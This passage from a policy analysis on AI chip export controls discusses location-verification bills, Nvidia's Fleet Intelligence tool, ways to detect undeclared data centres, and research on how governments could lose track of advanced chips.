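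The industry association may nevertheless be right that the requirements are untested. A demonstration on one GPU does not establish how often the system would wrongly flag honest customers, or how well it would withstand smugglers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that the bill does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. A trial on tens of thousands of chips in known locations would answer much of this, and CSET's proposed testing period could provide one.

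Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip could connect only after the licence was verified, which is much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that reports where its chips are. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor GPU performance across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers can also use it to prove their chips' identity and location in BIS audits.

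On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the estimated 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, and less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chip models it covers, or what happens to companies that refuse.

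Nvidia writes the software, the cloud company runs it and holds the location data, and BIS sees the records during an audit. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data at other times. BIS therefore depends for its data on the two companies that profit from selling and renting the chips, the kind of conflict of interest CSET wanted a third party to prevent. Signatures from the chips make it harder for the cloud company to alter the data, but Voltgrid News reports that the tool's signed attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which excludes the H100.

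The tool is most useful for checking customers who have something to lose, such as a cloud company that wants to keep buying chips. A smuggler has no reason to enrol. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia did not answer directly, but said governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion" relative to the computing capacity China already has, referring to diversion of US products.

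### Finding an undeclared data centre

A verifier can also look for unregistered chips without relying on a signal from the chips themselves. BIS already uses trade and licensing data, tips from industry, checks on foreign customers, and intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat intelligence as a separate layer of verification.

Sales records can reveal where chips went even if the buyer never declared a data centre. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes included purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi, who works for the nonprofit C4ADS, also mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already examining.

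Such records are much less useful when front companies make the purchases. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through such companies. CNAS (2025) proposed requiring companies to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would at least make gaps in the chain of ownership easier to see.

US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments they were investigating, according to two people quoted in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These devices can help prove a particular case but are not a way to count chips.

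Large data centres are hard to hide. At the power draw Parshall assumes for a small cluster, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 160 megawatts, enough for 125,000 American households. It would need extensive cooling equipment and either a large grid connection or its own power plant. Satellite images can show such a site being built, and electricity records can confirm that it is in use. Neither shows which chips are inside, so an inspector would still have to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

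Both methods work poorly for small sites. A 16-GPU cluster needs no special building, and its power use could go unnoticed behind a larger customer's meter, as Parshall found. A developer that spread its chips across many small sites would probably be easier to find through purchases, staff or network traffic than through overhead imagery.

### How governments could lose track

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide that they must. Barnett has in mind an agreement that bans training above a certain amount of computing and moves all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, which governments can do only with chips they can find.

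He describes 15 ways states could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers failed monitoring inside known data centres reversible because, as a last resort, states could switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, though they would lose the economic benefits of using the chips. Losing track of chips already sold is harder to reverse, because a government would first have to find them.

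Chips could be smuggled, and states could stockpile them before an agreement took effect or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Even an honest state would then have trouble convincing its rivals that it had no hidden chips.

Better training methods would make the same hidden chips more dangerous over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a training run that needed 100,000 GPUs would need about 11,000 at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast one. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how many missing chips a verifier could tolerate.

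Finished models pose a harder problem. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Governments would therefore have to track far smaller clusters to control a dangerous model that already existed than to prevent one from being trained. They also could not confirm that a rival had deleted every copy, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

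Barnett recommends acting early because governments may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it. He acknowledges that rules based on legal liability or company reports may not need such complete monitoring. For stricter agreements, the case for starting a chip register soon seems strong even if the dangers remain uncertain. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett thinks tracking new chips there is much easier than finding them after several resales.
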